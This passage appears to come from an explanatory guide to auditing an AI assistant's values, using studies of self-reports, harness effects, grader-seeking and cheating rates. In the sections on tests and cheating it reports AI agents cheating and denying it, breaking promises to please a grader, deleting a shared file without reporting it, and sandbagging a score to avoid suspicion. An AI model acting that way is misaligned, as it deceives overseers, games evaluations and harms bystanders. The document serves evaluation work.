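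Every model rated itself in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness. Yet in situations where people disagreed about what to do, most models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This mismatch alone is weak evidence against the self-ratings, because how often a model gives impulsive advice depends on how attractive the researchers made the impulsive option. The researchers also told the models to commit to one course of action, which they might not otherwise do. Stronger evidence is that the self-ratings poorly predicted which models gave more impulsive advice.

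*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two named values mattered more, for every pair from a list of 16, and both models ranked privacy 14th. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which each action served different values, and both models' choices put privacy first. For each model, the stated ranking correlated slightly negatively with the ranking its choices revealed.

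Models may also deny what they have just done. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. An auditor should therefore give little weight to what the assistant writes about its own values, however thoughtful it sounds.

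### Evidence that models have stable dispositions

People have characters even though they describe themselves badly, so a model's poor self-descriptions don't show that it lacks dispositions. Comparing what models produce in many situations is a better way to look for dispositions than asking models to describe themselves.

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) has models judge one another. Two models answer the same question, and a third decides which answer better fits a written set of principles, such as one describing universal kindness. The answering models aren't shown the principles, and the judge isn't shown which model wrote which answer. The method combines these judgments into a score for each model, giving more weight to judges that score well themselves. When people made the same comparisons, they disagreed with the models about as much as they disagreed with each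 other.

The researchers then gave five models five personas each: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. The persona explained 79 per cent of the variance in the scores and the underlying model explained 21 per cent, so some of a model's character persists when its instructions change. These percentages depend on the personas chosen, which were very different from one another. More similar personas would presumably have increased the model's share. Self-ratings were again unreliable. Among eight models without personas, Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score for kindness but came sixth.

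Chiu and colleagues also found some stability. The value rankings they inferred from models' choices were more consistent across subjects such as healthcare and education than the models' stated rankings were across different wordings of the question. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference to its choices.

Stable rankings can be misleading because models' scores may still change with the role they are given. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models short scenarios with two defensible options and counted how often each model picked the more secular or less obedient one. On average, the models picked it 80 per cent of the time when judging somebody else's behaviour, but only 57 per cent when acting as an agent. The rankings were more stable than the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, though some models in the middle of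 the ranking moved many places.

The researchers always presented each scenario's options in the same order. The option they were counting came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios they could classify automatically, so a model that tended to pick the second option regardless of content would have ranked high in every role. They had run a pilot that found no substantial effect of order, but the records don't include the pilot's size. An auditor can avoid this problem by presenting every scenario twice, with the options swapped the second time, as Chang and colleagues did with the answers they showed to their judges.

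### How tools and instructions change the result

The office assistant is a language model running in a harness, the software that connects the model to tools and tells it how to use them. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 4,335 tasks in simulated workplaces and services, producing more than 60,000 complete records of agents at work. Each task brings two values into conflict without mentioning either, and an AI judge scores everything the agent does, including which information it looks at.

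All 14 models ran in a simple harness, and three of them also ran in Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw. Changing the harness often changed the models' apparent values a great deal. In Codex, GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness fell from 5.96 to 3.29, while Kimi K2.5's rose from 4.18 to 7.67. Because the same harness can move two models' scores in opposite directions, the auditor can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

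Dong and colleagues say that these changes are as large as the differences between families of models. That comparison understates the differences between models, because it sets changes in single values against differences in averages over many values, and averages naturally vary less. On a single value, concern for scientific understanding, the 14 models ranged from 3.7 to 8.2 in the same harness. The results support the more modest conclusion that the model and the harness both affect the scores.

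Instructions matter too. The researchers chose a new order for five moral values and tried to get each of three models to adopt it. When they put the order in the prompt, an average of 1.3 values ended up in the right place, barely more than the average of one expected from a random order. When they built it into the harness as a "skill", a set of instructions that the agent can use while it works, the average was 3.7. They counted only the best of three harnesses for each model, which inflates the skill average, but the gap is large.

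The auditor should therefore test the assistant as the office will use it, with the same calendar software and instructions. A good result for the model alone is only weak evidence about the installed assistant. Her verdict should lapse if the firm changes the software or instructions, or if somebody gives the assistant more power.

### Whether measured values predict harm

Even a stable and well-measured disposition might not predict anything that matters to other people. Chiu and colleagues began to test this by comparing 28 models' choices in the dilemmas with their results on HarmBench, the set of harmful requests that Del Pinal and colleagues also used. Models whose choices favoured privacy (correlation 0.51), truthfulness (0.43) or respect (0.40) tended to be safer, but those that favoured care tended to be less safe (−0.48).

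Six of the 16 values had a statistically significant correlation, and chance alone would produce about one. So the choices predicted behaviour on a different kind of test, though only moderately well. The result for care should worry anyone who would judge an AI by how caring it seems. In the dilemmas, actions that served care were also about 1.7 times as likely as others to involve deception, perhaps because people sometimes lie out of kindness. That figure is less reliable than the HarmBench results, since the same AI model labelled both the values an action served and whether it was deceptive.

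HarmBench does not measure what happens to people after a model complies with a harmful request. Nobody appears to have traced a model's measured values to their effects on real bystanders.

### Telling motives apart

As with Betty and the stones, an assistant's motive affects how it will act in situations the auditor hasn't tested. An assistant that leaves rooms free because its developers want it to share may behave very differently from one that does so to get a high score.

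*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish a model that cares about what developers and users want from one that cares about the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs during training. The two models will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what developers and users want. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader and about the developers' and users' wishes.

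In one experiment, two copies of the same model were trained on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that followed the leadership would break the promise more often when it thought the leadership wanted the task finished, while one that followed the grader would break it more often when it thought the grader rewarded finishing.

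The researchers tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. The gap grew from 16 points to 78, which suggests that training had strengthened the model's disposition to do what it believes the grader rewards. In other experiments, the grader and the users preferred different coding styles, such as different kinds of loop, and late versions again tended to follow the grader's preference.

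To check the method, Højmark and colleagues used it on an open model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat, which should therefore get a high reading. Its behaviour shifted by 86 points towards whatever it believed the grader wanted, compared with 33 points for the original model.

Training on documents can change more than the intended belief. Both sets of documents made the earlier version of o3 keep its promises more often, probably because they discussed honesty so much. Comparing the two copies partly corrects for this, since both were trained on documents about honesty. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid being changed, and the two might behave differently when nobody is grading them.

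An auditor could adapt the experiment to the office by training one copy of the assistant on documents implying that its grader rewards pleasing the manager while users want rooms shared, and another copy on documents implying the reverse. However, only the developer can train most commercial models. Reading the assistant's written reasoning is easier but misses some cases. In one set of tests, the two versions of o3 mentioned a grader in about 31 per cent of cases and acted to please one in about 40 per cent.

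### What a rate of cheating shows

Most published tests of behaviour measure how often something happens without establishing the motive. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, scored as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. The agent deleted a large file that bystanders on another team were still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

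OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. These differences are far too large to be noise, and a firm choosing an assistant to manage shared resources should take them seriously.

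Agents with very different dispositions can have the same average score. Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 per cent, as would an agent that always cheated in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or one that cheated 8 per cent of the time in each. The first agent would be safe in most offices and dangerous in a few, so the auditor should ask for the results for each scenario.

The rate is even weaker evidence of motive. An agent that leaves the other team's file alone might care about the team, follow a rule against deleting files, or expect a grader to penalise the deletion. Agents with these different motives would get the same score until they faced a case where no rule applied and nobody was checking.

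Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes a stronger inference, that cheating on small tasks suggests trouble when the stakes are higher. InternetUA mentions some support for this, research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. The reverse inference is much weaker, because a low rate of cheating in one setting doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. The model in Vaid's main experiments rarely cheated alone but nearly always copied an accepted cheat.

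The AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules prohibit. A second AI model reads the full record of each run to look for such behaviour. Because this second model can miss cases, the institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

Models can also break the same rule for apparently different reasons. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but carried them out anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. A reminder of the rules would probably not have stopped either model, since both had already recognised them. The institute warns that the harm could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate of cheating stays constant. In the formula for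 T, the probability of a cheat would stay the same, but each cheat would thwart more.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods depend on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues trained their invented beliefs into the model because stating them in the prompt often revealed that it was being tested. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated the choice between the grader and the users as a test and wrote its code in the style the users preferred.

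Suppose the assistant takes rooms unfairly on 20 per cent of ordinary days, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the auditor will record a rate of 0.1 × 20 = 2 per cent. If she makes the tests more realistic and it recognises only half of them, she will record 10 per cent. A rate that rises as the tests become more realistic is therefore a warning. But a rate that stays at zero could mean the assistant behaves well or that it recognises every test.

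A model may also hide how well it has done. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An auditor who looked only at the test results would mistake this for a mediocre but honest performance.

She can partly avoid the problem by studying real use, as Sharma and colleagues did with conversations. Last month's booking log records real requests, so there was no test for the assistant to recognise. But by the time she studies the log, colleagues have already lost their rooms, and it will contain few of the rare circumstances that can determine the sign of T.

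### What a sound test must pass

An auditor has no known correct answers against which to check a measurement of an assistant's values. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, point out that economists have long had the same difficulty when they ask people what they would pay for something that nobody sells, such as a cleaner river. Economists can't check the answers against a market price, so they check whether the survey behaves as a sound one should. Most of these checks also apply to a test of the booking assistant.

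| Economists' term | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|
| Content validity | Do the scenarios resemble bookings that the assistant will really handle? |
| Theoretical validity | Does it give up rooms more readily when colleagues need them more, and ignore irrelevant details? |
| Convergent validity | Do different tests of the same disposition agree? |
| Criterion validity | Does it do what it says it would do? |
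| Reliability | Does the result survive repetition and a new version of the model? |
| Incentive compatibility | Does the test reward telling the auditor what she wants to hear? |
| Consequentiality | Does the assistant behave differently when it believes real people are affected? |

Alexander and Kling tried the approach on six models, asking each to advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner water at various levels of tax. At a minimum, support should fall as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round votes, including at $3,000 a year. When the researchers asked it for the highest tax worth paying, its typical answers were between $575 and $1,650. Anyone using only the votes would have concluded that it valued clean water at $3,000 a year or more. Alexander and Kling did not swap the order of "yes" and "no", so a simple response bias might explain the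 votes.

The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test of theoretical validity that the researchers could score, but their valuations were about four and six times as high as people's. The tests measure whether a model's answers are coherent, so an assistant that was consistently selfish would also pass.

Tests of AI values disagree in at least one case. Chiu and colleagues found that the leading models they tested ranked privacy first or second among 16 values. Dong and colleagues found that privacy ranked at or near the bottom of 14 everyday values for every model they tested. The two studies used different models and different lists of values, and "privacy" may not mean the same thing in both. Until someone explains the disagreement, an auditor shouldn't report that a model "values privacy" based on either test.

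### Auditing one disposition, step by step

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the assistant's habit of keeping rooms the manager doesn't need is a good one. The figures below are invented.

1. Describe the disposition and choose a baseline. She defines it as refusing to release a room when a colleague asks for it and the manager has no confirmed meeting. Her baseline is an assistant that refuses in 20 per cent of such cases, which the developers could have trained at little cost. There is no published method for choosing a baseline, so she has to defend her choice.

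2. Write balanced tests. In half of them the calendar software asks "Keep this room?", and in the other half "Release this room?" The assistant answers yes to 80 per cent of the first kind and 60 per cent of the second. It therefore keeps the room in 80 per cent of the first cases and 40 per cent of the second, an average of 60 per cent. It also says yes 20 points more often than an unbiased assistant would. The method for separating the two is published.

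3. Run the tests in the office's own harness, with one copy of the assistant and then with several. Published methods exist for both, including those of Dong and colleagues and of Vaid. Here the rate stays at 60 per cent, which is 40 points above the baseline.

4. Check the test itself. She can use published checks to see whether the assistant releases more rooms when colleagues need them more, and whether the result survives repetition. Checking whether it behaves differently when it believes the stakes are real is possible in principle, but Alexander and Kling did not try it.

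5. Look for the motive, and for signs that the assistant recognised the tests. Training copies on contrasting beliefs is a published method, but she needs the developer's help to use it. No published method can assure her that the assistant took a test for real life.

6. Estimate how often the circumstances arise. The booking log shows that colleagues ask for such rooms ten times a week, so the habit leads to four extra refusals. To learn about rare accidents and about colleagues who have given up asking, she has to interview people, and there is no standard procedure for turning what they say into probabilities.

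7. Estimate what the refusals do to other people. The published measures of a bystander's power work in small simulated worlds, but in an office she has to ask the colleagues what happened next. Perhaps between a quarter and three-quarters of the refusals cost somebody a meeting, which comes to between one and three meetings a week.

8. Weigh the losses against the gains. The manager's plans sometimes change, and the spare rooms save her half a meeting a week. If all meetings count equally, the net loss is between half a meeting and two and a half. Formulas for combining gains and losses are published, but the people in the office have to choose the weights. Even at the lower end of the range, the habit is a bad one unless one of the manager's meetings is worth more than two of her colleagues'.
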